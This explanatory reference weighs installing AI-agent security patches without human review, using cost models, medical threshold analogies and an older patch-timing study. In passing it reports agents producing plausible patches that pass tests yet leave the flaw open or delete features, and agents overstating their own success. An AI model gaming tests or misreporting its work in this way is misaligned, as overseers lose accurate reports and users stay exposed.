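# When to apply an automated security patch without human approval

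## The choice between an unreviewed patch and a longer exposure

An automated patch is a code change, written by software, that is meant to fix a security flaw. Today the software is usually an AI agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code by itself. The patch can be ready well before anyone has time to review it, so someone has to decide whether to install it without review. Installing it immediately closes the flaw early if the patch is good, but may stop the system or open a new flaw if it is bad. Waiting for human approval gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw that the organisation already knows about.

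Administrators faced a version of this choice before AI. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, describes the trade-off. Deploying a patch quickly gives attackers less time but raises the risk that an untested patch disrupts operations. Testing first lowers that risk but gives attackers more time, uses staff time and can still miss problems. AI agents have since made patches faster to write, but approval still has to wait until the right person is free. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA for systems that find and fix flaws without human help, teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

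Suppose an agent searching the code on an online shop's public server finds a flaw in the page where customers print invoices. The page puts whatever the customer enters as an order number into a command that the server runs, so a visitor can type a command of their own after the number and the server will run that too. Security engineers call this command injection. The agent writes a fix within an hour, but the engineer who must approve it won't be free for five days.

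### The terms

The flaw on the invoice page is a vulnerability, which the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. Here all three are at risk, because an intruder could read customers' addresses, change prices or shut the site down. An exploit is the input or program that carries out such an attack. A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or program that shows the flaw is real by triggering it, such as an order number that makes the server write a harmless file.

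Many flaws also carry a CVE number, an identifier that ensures everyone discussing a flaw means the same one. The shop's flaw may never get one, because the CVE Program tells the organisations that assign the numbers not to give them to flaws in products that were never publicly available. If the shop's own developers wrote the invoice page, it is such a product, and the shop can't use public lists that sort flaws by CVE number to judge how much danger it is in.

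Souppaya and Scarfone define a patch as a change to installed software that corrects a security or functionality problem or adds a capability. The exposure window is the time during which an attacker can exploit a known flaw on a given system. It closes only when the patch takes effect on the running machine, which may require a restart. The review delay is the time that waiting for approval adds to that window, which is five days for the shop. Rollback means uninstalling the patch, returning to the previous version or restoring the machine from a backup. The shop can do this if a patch causes trouble, but it also brings the old flaw back.

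An agent normally checks its patch before handing it over. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), which describes a patching system that competed in the DARPA contest, lists the usual steps. The system compiles the patched program, tries to reproduce the vulnerability, and then runs the project's tests to see whether the program still does its job. These are mostly regression tests, which check whether a change has broken parts of the software that worked before. According to a note in the international testing standard, reproduced in imbus' *regression testing* entry, whether a set of regression tests is sufficient depends on the software and on the change.

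A patch is plausible if it passes every available check, but correct only if it closes the flaw and does no harm. Kim and colleagues concede that correctness is extremely difficult to verify automatically in large software. Researchers therefore compare plausible patches by hand with a human developer's fix, as the survey *SoK* (2025) describes. The shop can't do this when it must decide whether to install a patch, because it has no human fix yet.

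### How a patch can be wrong

A patch can break a feature. If the agent deletes the code that produces invoices, for example, the PoC stops working, but the invoice page does too. During development, Kim and colleagues saw some of their agents quickly produce patches that removed a function or returned from it early. Such patches often count as plausible when a project has few functional tests.

A patch can also leave the flaw open. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) gives an example very close to the shop's. An agent had to repair code that built a shell command from outside input. It added a check on the input's length, renamed some variables and kept the dangerous call. The program ran, and the tests passed because they used only benign inputs. An attacker could still have got through with a short enough command. The paper distinguishes patches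 that omit the needed defence from those that apply an incomplete one, but either kind would leave the shop believing it had closed a hole that was still open.

A patch can also add a new flaw. The agent might stop using the command and save each invoice as a file in a public folder, where anyone who guesses the file's name can read a stranger's address. The original proof-of-concept exploit fails and customers get their invoices, but the shop has replaced one vulnerability with another. A patch can create a new problem even when the code change is not at fault. Souppaya and Scarfone warn that installing a patch can inadvertently alter a system's security settings.

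Gu, Barr and colleagues worked out a formal version of this for ordinary bugs, with human programmers in mind, in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*. Let I be the set of all inputs that trigger the bug, C the part of I that the fix handles properly, and N the set of other inputs on which the fixed program now misbehaves. They call C the coverage of the fix and N its disruption, and an ideal fix satisfies

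C = I and N = ∅.

A PoC is a single member of I. Replaying it shows that this one input is in C and leaves the rest of I unexamined, while regression tests sample the inputs outside I in search of members of N. Neither check can establish the equation unless the tests cover everything, which they practically never do. (N lumps together broken functions and new security flaws. For the shop it is better to keep them apart, since it will notice one of them much sooner.)

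In one example, a programmer took three months and three attempts to add a missing feature to Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, although the final fix was less than 100 lines. His first attempt skipped one mode of operation, and he wrote in a code comment that he did not know what to do about it. His second handled every triggering input but failed the regression tests. The third worked. Getting C and N right together was difficult before AI agents existed, and it can be difficult even in a small program.

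What counts as a correct patch is partly a matter of definition. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet for the password-manager company 1Password, counts a patch as successful if it closes all known exploit paths and makes no erroneous change to the application's behaviour. This standard doesn't cover undiscovered exploit paths, though it is hard to see what a tester could use instead. *CodeMechanic* (2026), on a tool that generates temporary fixes for memory errors, has a category for patches that block the reported access but may silently mishandle malformed input. Such a patch could be reasonable for one operator to run for a week but unacceptable to another even for an hour.

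Some patch errors are also noticed sooner than others. A broken invoice page draws complaints the same day, and rolling back the patch fixes the page but reopens the flaw. If the patch fails to close the flaw, nobody complains. During the five days, this does the shop about as much harm as waiting would have, because the server is just as vulnerable. The extra harm comes afterwards, if the shop has recorded the flaw as closed and the engineer never looks at it. If the patch adds a new flaw, it puts the shop at risk immediately, and nobody is looking for it.

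### Two places to ask for approval

A fix reaches a server in two steps. First, somebody merges the change, which means accepting it into the source code. Later, a person or a program builds a new version from that code and installs it on a running system. An organisation can require human approval at both steps, only one, or neither.

Merging a patch doesn't end users' exposure until they install it, and a bad patch that has been merged but not installed has done little damage yet. Developers lose only the time it takes to find and remove it. If they miss it, it affects everyone who installs the next version. When a company writes software for its own use, the bad patch affects only that company, but when the maintainers of a widely used open-source package approve one, it affects people outside the project.

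In the interview *GitHub Agentic Autofix* (2026), Help Net Security asked Marcelo Oliveira of the code-hosting company GitHub whose incident it is when an AI-written patch closes one weakness and opens another. Oliveira answered that GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests, and that customers decide what they merge. GitHub has an interest in this answer because it sells the product, and "accountable" leaves open who pays for a breach. Still, the answer seems right that the loss falls first on the customer who merged the patch, since the incident happens in that customer's systems.

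The operator of the system suffers the consequences of an error at installation. The shop loses sales while the page is down and has to deal with the intruder if the patch let one in. It is also harmed by delay, so in principle it can weigh both risks, but in practice it leaves out some of the harm, because the customers whose addresses leak have no say in the decision. Souppaya and Scarfone write that organisations also tend to see an outage from a patch as self-inflicted and an outage from an attack as harm done by a third party, which makes waiting feel safer than it is. They add that disruptions from patching are largely controllable and disruptions from incidents largely are not. That argument is persuasive when a patch breaks a function, but much less so when it leaves the flaw open or adds a new one, since an operator cannot control a problem he does not know about.

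The shop could install the agent's fix on the server today and still require the engineer's approval to change the source code. When he reviews the fix in five days, he either accepts or replaces it, so a mistake that he would have caught lasts five days instead of indefinitely. However, if anyone builds a new version in the meantime from source code that lacks the fix, the flaw returns. In other organisations, systems install whatever developers merge as soon as the tests pass, so approval of the source code is the only approval.

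### Vendor updates and newly written fixes

Phones and laptops install updates every day without asking anyone, and Souppaya and Scarfone treat automation as indispensable because no organisation can keep up with the number of patches by hand. That does not mean the shop should install its agent's fix in the same way, because the evidence for a vendor's tested update is different from the evidence for code that a machine wrote an hour ago.

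A careful vendor reviews and tests an update before releasing it, and other customers have often installed it first. The vendor also has a track record, and Souppaya and Scarfone advise organisations to consider how often a developer's patches have problems. The receiving machine largely has to confirm that the file is authentic and unaltered, a check that Souppaya and Scarfone keep separate from testing. The shop's own fix passes this check trivially because the agent wrote it on the premises, but passing doesn't show that the fix works. No other machine has run the fix, so the shop has to judge it by the PoC, its own regression tests and whatever it knows about the agent's earlier patches.

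A vendor's public update also helps attackers find the flaw, because anyone can compare the new version with the old one, and the changed lines tend to show where it is. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that Google found a system doing this around the clock, writing attacks from the comparison and launching them against websites that had not yet installed the fix, with no human involved. Delaying a published update therefore leaves the flaw open while others can learn about it. Attackers can't make this comparison with the shop's private code, although an outsider who probes the invoice page may still find the flaw.

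Automatic updates usually involve a comparatively well-tested patch and well-informed attackers, which are both reasons to act quickly. The shop's patch is barely tested, and as far as the shop knows, attackers have not noticed the flaw. The choice is more awkward when a flaw in a widely used package becomes public before its vendor has a patch ready and an agent offers one, because the patch is barely tested but attackers can already know about the flaw. Open-source projects can accidentally create a similar situation when they accept a fix in public, because anyone who reads the change can see the flaw while users' machines still run the old version.

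### What the shop has to compare

Besides installing the patch or waiting, the shop could disable the vulnerable feature or use firewalls to isolate the vulnerable machine, which are among the responses that Souppaya and Scarfone list. The shop might manage for five days without invoices, but not without its checkout. Souppaya and Scarfone note that only a patch, an update or an upgrade can remove a vulnerability completely without removing functionality. If the flaw is in a part the business cannot do without, the shop still has to choose between installing the patch and waiting.

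Waiting five days for the engineer's review helps the shop only if he would recognise a bad patch. The delay does harm if an attacker might get in before he has read it. Installing the patch immediately avoids that risk if the patch is correct, but no one can be certain of that beforehand. The shop can instead estimate how often patches like this one are correct and compare that with the break-even correctness rate, above which installing without prior approval has the lower expected loss. This rate can differ between flaws, since some attract attackers within hours and others never do. It can also differ between systems, since an hour's outage is a nuisance for an invoice page but may be much more serious in a hospital. The decision therefore depends on how high the rate is and whether the patches that agents now write reach it.

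## How correct a patch must be before skipping approval pays

The shop can compare installing the patch now with waiting for the engineer by estimating the average loss from each choice. This reference uses its own simple model, which is similar to one doctors have used since the 1970s to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

### The cost of each choice

Let λ, the exploit rate, be the chance per day that someone exploits the open flaw on this particular server, and let T be the review delay in days. If λ stays constant, the probability of a breach before the review ends is

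p = 1 − e^(−λT).

At 2% a day and a delay of five days, p is about 9.5%.

The breach loss L is what the shop expects to lose if someone exploits the flaw. The bad-patch loss B is what it expects to lose from deploying an incorrect patch, and R is the cost of the engineer's time. The review catch rate d is the share of incorrect patches that the engineer would detect. The patch has probability c of closing the flaw and probability h of doing harm, which means causing an outage, adding a new flaw, or leaving open a flaw that the shop records as closed.

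If the shop installs the patch now and nobody ever reviews it, the expected cost is

(1 − c)pL + hB.

With probability 1 − c the flaw stays open over the five days, and with probability h the patch does harm. If the shop waits, the expected cost is

pL + R + (1 − d)hB.

The flaw is now certain to stay open for five days, the engineer costs R, and he still lets through a share 1 − d of the harmful patches. (When he catches one, the model has him replace it with a working fix on the spot, which is generous to him.)

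For a patch that leaves the flaw open, B should exclude the first five days of exposure, which pL already counts. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) warns doctors against the same kind of double counting, in which one event enters a calculation as both a probability and a loss.

Subtracting one cost from the other shows that the shop should patch now if

cpL + R > dhB.

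The left side is what the shop gains by not waiting, which is the breaches it avoids and the engineer's time it saves. The right side is the harm his review would have prevented. Harm he would have missed cancels out because the shop suffers it either way.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives a similar rule for passing a classifier's decisions on environmental data to a human. A case goes to the human when the expected cost of the machine's error exceeds the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's errors. The rule doesn't include the cost of waiting for review. For a security patch that cost is pL, and it can outweigh all the others.

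A single correctness rate is easier to use than c and h. Let q be the probability that the patch closes the flaw and does no harm, and suppose that every other patch fails on both counts. Then c = q and h = 1 − q, the condition becomes qpL + R > d(1 − q)B, and collecting the terms in q gives the break-even correctness rate

q* = (dB − R) / (dB + pL).

If the review costs more than dB, q* is negative and no patch is worth holding back for it.

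### The shop's break-even rate

Suppose a breach would cost the shop $2 million and a bad patch $500,000. The engineer catches 60% of incorrect patches and is free in five days, and λ is 0.02. R can be set to zero because a few hours of his time cost little compared with the other sums. Then pL is about $190,000, dB is $300,000, and q* is about 0.61.

If the agent's patches are correct 70% of the time, patching now costs the shop about $207,000 on average, and waiting costs about $250,000. If they are correct 50% of the time, patching now costs about $345,000 and waiting costs about $290,000. The averages are over many such decisions, and the cost in any single week will be different.

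The table shows what happens to q* when one part of the case changes and the rest stays as it was.

| Change to the shop's case | pL | dB | q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (λ = 0.02, T = 5 days) | $190,000 | $300,000 | 0.61 |
| λ = 0.002 | $20,000 | $300,000 | 0.94 |
| λ = 0.2 | $1,264,000 | $300,000 | 0.19 |
| Engineer free in 1 day | $40,000 | $300,000 | 0.88 |
| Engineer free in 10 days | $363,000 | $300,000 | 0.45 |
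| Engineer catches every bad patch | $190,000 | $500,000 | 0.72 |
| Engineer catches 20% of bad patches | $190,000 | $100,000 | 0.34 |
| L and B both ten times larger | $1,903,000 | $3,000,000 | 0.61 |
| Only B ten times larger | $190,000 | $3,000,000 | 0.94 |
| Only L ten times larger | $1,903,000 | $300,000 | 0.14 |

The required accuracy depends heavily on the exploit rate, which is the number the shop knows least about. If attackers are unlikely to find the invoice page, the agent has to be right about 94 times in 100 to justify skipping approval. If they are already attacking similar shops, with a 20% chance of a breach each day, even a patch that is probably wrong is worth installing, because the server would otherwise have a 63% chance of a breach before the engineer opened the file.

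An organisation that distrusts its agent can pay for an engineer on call, which shortens the wait for approval and so raises q*. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) modelled the race between patching and exploitation and found that the main delay was in deploying patches. Removing all the delay in writing them had only a small effect on the share of systems open to attack. Similarly, in the shop, an agent that finishes in ten minutes instead of an hour makes almost no difference if the engineer is away until next week.

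A poor reviewer lowers q*, because waiting for his review achieves less. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on 55 plausible but wrong patches and concluded that no setting could be relied on to stop them and that AI review should complement tests. An AI review takes only minutes, though, so the shop can still run one on every patch and then decide whether to wait for the engineer as well.

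A more critical system can have a higher L, a higher B, or both. If everything on a server is worth ten times as much, both losses grow tenfold and q* stays at 0.61. The shop should then demand no more of the agent than before, even though a wrong decision costs ten times as much. However, an owner who would be bankrupted by a single $20 million loss has reason to look beyond averages. If only B grows tenfold, as it might on a machine that runs a production line, q* rises to 0.94. It falls to 0.14 if only L does, as might happen with an archive of customer records that nobody needs on a given day. Whether a critical system's patches should wait for approval therefore depends partly on whether it is critical because of the potential damage from a breach or from a stoppage.

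The formula is somewhat too strict when incorrect patches still close the flaw. *PatchBench* (2026), a test of 11 agents on 213 patching tasks, suggests that many generated patches stop the crash by changing what the program was supposed to do. Such a patch does harm but still keeps the attacker out. If all the agent's incorrect patches were like this, c would be 1 and the break-even rate would be 1 − (pL + R)/(dB), or 0.37 for the shop instead of 0.61. The true rate is between these two and depends on how many of the agent's incorrect patches close the flaw. An organisation with records of both kinds of failure can use c and h in the original inequality instead of q.

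### Installing first and reviewing afterwards

If the shop installs the patch today and the engineer still reviews it in five days, a bad patch does some harm before he gets to it. Call this part of the loss B_T. After that, harm continues only if he misses the error, so the expected cost is

(1 − c)pL + hB_T + (1 − d)h(B − B_T) + R.

Compared with waiting, R cancels because the shop pays for the review in both cases, and so does the harm from errors that the engineer misses. Installing first is cheaper if cpL > dhB_T, which gives

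q* = dB_T / (dB_T + pL).

If B_T is $100,000, q* is 0.24. An agent that is right about a quarter of the time is good enough if the engineer checks its work afterwards, but without that review the shop would need one that is right 61% of the time.

This depends on most of the $500,000 loss coming late, as it does when a patch leaves the flaw open. If the patch adds a new flaw, the loss can come sooner, since an attacker may find the flaw in the first five days, and rolling back the code doesn't undo the theft of customers' addresses. A patch that writes wrong amounts into the order records unnoticed can also cause early damage that a rollback doesn't repair. Where damage is quick and permanent, B_T is close to B and q* is close to 0.61 again. A staged rollout, which puts the patch on a small share of machines first, would lower B_T, but the shop has only one server.

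The engineer also has to do the later review, but he will be tempted to work on something else once the patch is running and the customers are happy. If he does only 70% of these reviews, the expected early harm rises from $100,000 to 0.7 × $100,000 + 0.3 × $500,000, or $220,000, and q* rises to 0.41. An organisation that adopts this policy should probably have the patch expire, or raise an alarm, if nobody has approved it by a fixed date.

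Dropping the review altogether is harder to justify. A review after installation is worth its cost as long as R is below dh(B − B_T). That limit is $24,000 for an agent that is right 90% of the time and $2,400 for one that is right 99% of the time, and even the lower figure pays for a fair amount of an engineer's time. So the shop mostly has to decide when the engineer reads the patch. Skipping review entirely makes sense only if the agent is very reliable or bad patches do little lasting damage to the system.

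### Isolating the service instead

So far the shop has had to leave the flaw open while it waits. It could instead switch off the invoice page for five days, at a cost M in lost business and annoyed customers. If this removes the risk of a breach completely and the review costs nothing, the break-even rate for patching without review is

q* = 1 − M / (dB + pL).

Suppose five days without invoices cost $30,000. Then q* rises from 0.61 to 0.94, and the agent would need to be very good for an unreviewed patch to beat closing the page. Against installing first and reviewing afterwards, q* is 0.88. If the flaw were in the checkout and closing it cost $150,000, q* would be 0.69. Once M reaches $190,000, which is pL, closing the service saves nothing over leaving it running, and q* returns to 0.61.

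A partial measure may be cheaper. If the shop's order numbers contain only digits, a firewall rule could reject any request with other characters in that field. If the rule cost $5,000 to set up and maintain, and cut λ from 0.02 to 0.002, the remaining expected loss from breaches would be about $20,000 and q* would be 0.95. The rule is also an unreviewed change, and it would block customers if some old order numbers contained letters. But an administrator can read it in a minute and remove it just as quickly, which is seldom true of a patch to the code.

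Temporary isolation is therefore the first option to evaluate. It stops being attractive when switching off the service is expensive, or when the wait is so long that M, which grows daily, reaches the risk that isolation removes.

### The treatment threshold in medicine

Doctors make nearly the same calculation when they decide how probable a disease must be before they treat it, because treatment helps patients who have the disease and harms those who don't. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* gives the examples of malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it is not very probable because it kills quickly, and lung cancer, which a doctor will want to be almost certain of before starting chemotherapy.

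Pauker and Kassirer put this into a formula in 1975. As Djulbegovic and colleagues restate it, the doctor should treat if the probability of disease exceeds

1 / (1 + benefit/harm),

where the benefit is what treatment gains for a patient with the disease and the harm is what it costs a patient without it. For the shop, the benefit of a correct patch is the avoided breach loss pL and the harm of an incorrect one is B. With a free review that catches everything, q* is 1 / (1 + pL/B), or 0.72, which is the 1975 formula with different labels.

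The 1975 version applied when no further test was available. Pauker and Kassirer's second paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added a test that has risks of its own and can be wrong, and this produced two thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor does nothing, above the "test-treatment" threshold he treats without testing, and between them he tests and follows the result. Engineering review plays the part of the test, so q* corresponds to the test-treatment threshold. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, writes out the algebra. In words, his test-treatment threshold is

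(s × harm − test cost) / (s × harm + m × loss from not treating),

where s is the share of healthy patients whom the test clears and m is the share of sick patients whom it misses. If "healthy" becomes "incorrect patch", s becomes d, the harm becomes B and the test cost becomes R, which reproduces q* except for the last term. In medicine a test hurts a sick patient when it gives the wrong answer. Reviewing a patch costs the shop pL even when the engineer gives the right answer, because the damage comes from the delay.

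Kohn's test can miss a sick patient, but the patch model assumes that the shop's engineer never rejects a good patch. If he wrongly rejected one correct patch in ten and needed another five days to write his own, waiting for his approval would be a worse choice, and q* would fall slightly, from 0.61 to 0.59. The lower threshold also has a counterpart, since some patches are so unlikely to be right that the engineer would do better to write his own than to read them. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters built at Google for this purpose. One predicts from the bug report whether the repair agent is likely to succeed at all, and the other rejects weak patches before a developer sees them.

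Unlike the doctor, who is unsure of the diagnosis, the shop knows what is wrong but not whether the patch will work. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) covers both kinds of doubt and derives, among other things, how likely a treatment must be to work before it is worth giving. This is close to what q* measures for a patch. Doubt about the diagnosis can matter for software too, since a scanner may report a flaw that nobody can reach. If there were an even chance that the shop's flaw was real, pL would halve and q* would rise to 0.76. A working PoC removes most of this doubt, which is a good reason to require one before installing a patch in a hurry.

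Doctors' treatment decisions can differ widely from what such formulas recommend. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed five studies of when doctors start treating tuberculosis. For tuberculosis that a sputum smear misses, the calculated thresholds were around a 2% to 3% probability of disease, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. The doctors' estimates of the individual risks were close to those in the literature, and the gap appeared when they had to combine those estimates. One explanation is that doctors give more weight to a death caused by their own unjustified treatment than to one that results from withholding treatment. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, include this in a formula as regret of commission and regret of omission.

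System administrators may well lean the same way, since Souppaya and Scarfone remark that organisations see an outage caused by a patch as self-inflicted. If the shop's manager counts every dollar of bad-patch loss twice, the threshold q* rises from 0.61 to 0.76. Djulbegovic and colleagues include such a weight in their version of the threshold because patients value harms and benefits differently. The weight is less defensible when the manager mainly wants to avoid blame.

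Doctors require less certainty before treating urgent cases, which is consistent with the arithmetic. De Rooij and colleagues report a study in which doctors chose how to manage hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. Their choices implied that treating without a test was better once the probability of tuberculosis exceeded 97% for a stable hospital patient and 23% for an unstable one. These thresholds are close to the shop's figures for a quiet flaw and a flaw under heavy attack, but the similarity is a coincidence of the numbers chosen.

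### Assumptions that can change the answer

The shop does not know q, and the agent is a poor source for it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three AI models attempt 100 general programming tasks, then asked the same models to review the finished patches and estimate each one's chance of success. GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, while the actual success rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro gave 77% against 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 61% against 27%. A shop with a break-even rate of 0.61 that believed the 73% estimate would install patches it should have held back. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs first reduced its overconfidence but did not eliminate it. The tasks weren't security fixes and newer models may do better, so the success rates are weak evidence about today's patches. The size of the gap is still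 a reason not to let an agent decide whether it needs approval.

A track record is better evidence, but it takes longer to build than people expect. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) examines how many approvals an agent should collect before its operator stops checking a given type of action. Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, a company that makes software for controlling agents' actions. They point out that after ten clean approvals in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%, at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, seven correct patches in a row would be enough to show that an agent's probability of producing a correct patch exceeds 0.61, but showing that it exceeds 0.94 would take nearly fifty. The record is useful only if someone checked that each patch was correct and not merely plausible, and if later patches resemble the earlier ones.

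That last condition matters because q describes a group of patches, and the shop can choose the group. In Cambronero and colleagues' tests on 174 bugs reported by people at Google, 11% of the agent's patches passed a hidden test. Among patches that survived the strictest combination of filters, 53% did, although far fewer bugs then got a patch. These tests again used ordinary bugs and an older model. But a team whose agent falls short of q* overall may find that the agent exceeds q* on, say, one-line changes in well-tested code, and can then skip prior approval for those changes alone.

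A further assumption is that the engineer is as good at catching this agent's mistakes as he is at catching mistakes in general. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out why this may be false. Let b be the chance that the author gets a given problem wrong and t the chance that the checker misses the error. The share of cases in which an error gets past both is

E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t),

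where E stands for the average and the covariance Cov is positive if the problems that defeat one also tend to defeat the other. Suppose half the shop's flaws are easy, with b = 0.1 and t = 0.2, and half are hard, with b = 0.5 and t = 0.6. On average the agent is wrong 30% of the time and the engineer misses 40%, so one might expect 12% of patches to be wrong and get through. The actual figure is 16%. The engineer misses more than half of the agent's real errors, his effective d is 0.47 instead of 0.6, and q* drops to 0.55. It drops because waiting for him has become less useful, and the patches are no better than before.

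There is good evidence that different AI systems make some of the same mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents from several companies write the same missile-launch program, then ran the 48 versions that passed a first screening on a million test inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their errors were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Letting three versions vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, so a second agent is worth having even if it is not independent. The experiment tested agents on writing programs, not reviewing them, and it doesn't show how often a human would share an agent's errors.

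Ghanem notes that a human reviewer also stops being a separate check if he reads the machine's verdict before forming his own view. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related theoretical result, that combining a person and an AI adds little when they have largely the same information and the person overlooks the overlap. An engineer who reads the agent's explanation, reruns its PoC and looks at its test results has seen what the agent saw. He would be more useful if he attacked the patched page himself before looking at any of the agent's work.

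The model also covers only one flaw at a time. In practice, patches queue for the same engineer, and each one he reads delays the others. If the queue doubles the shop's delay to ten days, q* falls from 0.61 to 0.45 for every patch in it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies this problem for agents that need a human to clear up a missing requirement, and finds that whether an agent should interrupt depends on how available the person is and what the other agents need. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* shows that fixed review time is best spent on the cases with the largest expected saving, and that each further review saves less than the one before. For the shop, the saving from holding a patch back is dhB − cpL − R. So the engineer should spend his time on patches that could do great harm to systems that nobody is attacking, and let the urgent ones be installed without his approval.

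Unreviewed patches can also affect one another, because an agent writes its next fix on top of its last one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a cost formula in which the harm from each unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If the harm per action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. At four fifths of the review cost, that share falls to 8%, and once the harm exceeds the review cost, the best policy is to review everything. The shop would be in that last group, since even at q = 0.9 an unreviewed patch carries an expected harm of $50,000. But the formula leaves out the cost of delay, and with a breach risk of $190,000 during the wait, reviewing everything beforehand could be the more expensive policy. The growth in harm still applies, so B should rise as unreviewed patches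 accumulate in the same code, which is another reason to review them soon after installation.

Finally, λ is unlikely to stay constant. Attackers choose their targets partly by what defenders do, which is why *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) analyses patching rules as a game. A flaw also becomes much easier to exploit once somebody publishes working attack code. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* describes how doctors adjust their threshold as the patient's condition changes, and the shop should do the same. Suppose λ is 0.002 on Monday and the shop rightly decides to wait. On Wednesday, with three days left, someone posts an attack on invoice pages of this kind. λ jumps to 0.2, and q* for the remaining three days falls from 0.96 to 0.25. The shop should now install the patch, even though it has learned nothing new about it.

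## Models in which the risks change with time

The shop's formula used a constant exploit rate. If the rate varies and λ(t) is its value on day t, the probability of a breach during a delay of T days is

p = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt),

where the integral adds up the daily rates. Two days at 0.002 followed by three days at 0.2 give about 45%. The probability that the patch is bad can also change, because people may learn more about it while they wait. A model from 2002 lets both risks change. It concerns patches from vendors, and administrators who put off installing them were mostly hoping that somebody else would try them first.

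### Patching too early and too late

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, start from two risks that change in opposite directions after a vendor releases a patch. At first, customers know very little about how well the patch works. People find faults as they install it, so if none have been reported after some weeks, the patch is less likely to be bad. Meanwhile, the risk of attack rises as more attackers hear of the flaw and share tools for exploiting it.

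Let p_fail(t) be the probability, given what people know on day t, that the patch will cause a failure. Let p_breach(t) be the probability that leaving the patch off will lead to a breach. Recovering from a bad patch costs e_recover, recovering from a breach costs e_breach, and installing the patch costs e_patch. The administrator should patch on the first day on which

p_fail(t)·e_recover + e_patch ≤ p_breach(t)·e_breach.

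The left side is the expected cost of patching and the right side is the expected cost of not patching. If installation costs almost nothing and a breach costs C times as much as a bad patch, the condition shortens to p_fail(t) ≤ C·p_breach(t). For the shop C is 4, so it would install a patch with a 20% chance of failing once the chance of a breach reached 5%. (Beattie and colleagues leave out the option of switching the service off, because they think that anyone who can afford to do that probably shouldn't be running it. The shop, which can spare its invoice page only briefly, might disagree.)

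To estimate p_fail, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001, 24 of which had no patch to assess. Vendors revised or withdrew 20 of the other 112 patches (18%). The median time before somebody announced the fault was 17.5 days. The average was 64 days, partly because one fault took 500. Vendors replaced 19 of the 20 bad patches, and 3 of the replacements were also faulty, though three cases are too few to show much.

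The counts are rough. A patch that nobody revised counted as good, whether or not it worked. One Microsoft patch counted as bad for six months because it conflicted with a later update, although that update did not exist for the first four months. The 18% also reflects vendors' errors from 25 years ago, so it is a poor guide to an AI agent's error rate today.

Beattie and colleagues recommend installing patches 10 or 30 days after release, where the curve of faults over time bends. This advice does not follow from the inequality, which requires a value for p_breach(t), and they had no curve for it. The 10 and 30 days therefore depend only on when vendors corrected their patches, and not on how likely a site is to be attacked. The closest evidence on breaches came from an experiment with deliberately vulnerable machines, in which attackers could break into an old, unpatched Linux system within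 days. The researchers concluded that each site has to measure its own risk. The two dates also rest on 20 bad patches, and the researchers acknowledge that the bends could be an accident of the sample. After 10 days, at least 10 of the 112 patches still had an unannounced fault.

### Why the crossing point is the wrong day

Beattie and colleagues illustrate their rule with a graph in which the risk from a bad patch falls and the risk from a breach rises. They claim that the total risk is lowest where the two curves cross, but this is generally false. For example, if the bad-patch risk on day t is 100e^(−t/10) and the breach risk is 2t, the curves cross at about day 13, but their sum is lowest at about day 16.

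The administrator should keep waiting only while the bad-patch risk is falling faster than the breach risk is rising, regardless of when the two risks are equal. Waiting from day 13 to day 14 is worthwhile because it lowers the bad-patch risk by about 2.6 and raises the breach risk by 2. After day 16, another day adds more risk than it removes.

In this example the mistake hardly matters, since the total is 53 at the crossing and 52 at its lowest point. It matters more when the patch is fairly safe to begin with. If the bad-patch risk is 10e^(−t/10), the curves cross after three and a half days, when the total is 14. The total is 10 on day 0 and only rises from there, so the administrator should patch immediately.

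The inequality goes wrong because it compares patching today with never patching. An administrator who can also patch tomorrow needs to compare patching today with patching tomorrow. The installation cost then has little effect on his decision, because he incurs it whichever day he chooses, whereas in the 2002 rule a higher installation cost makes him wait longer.

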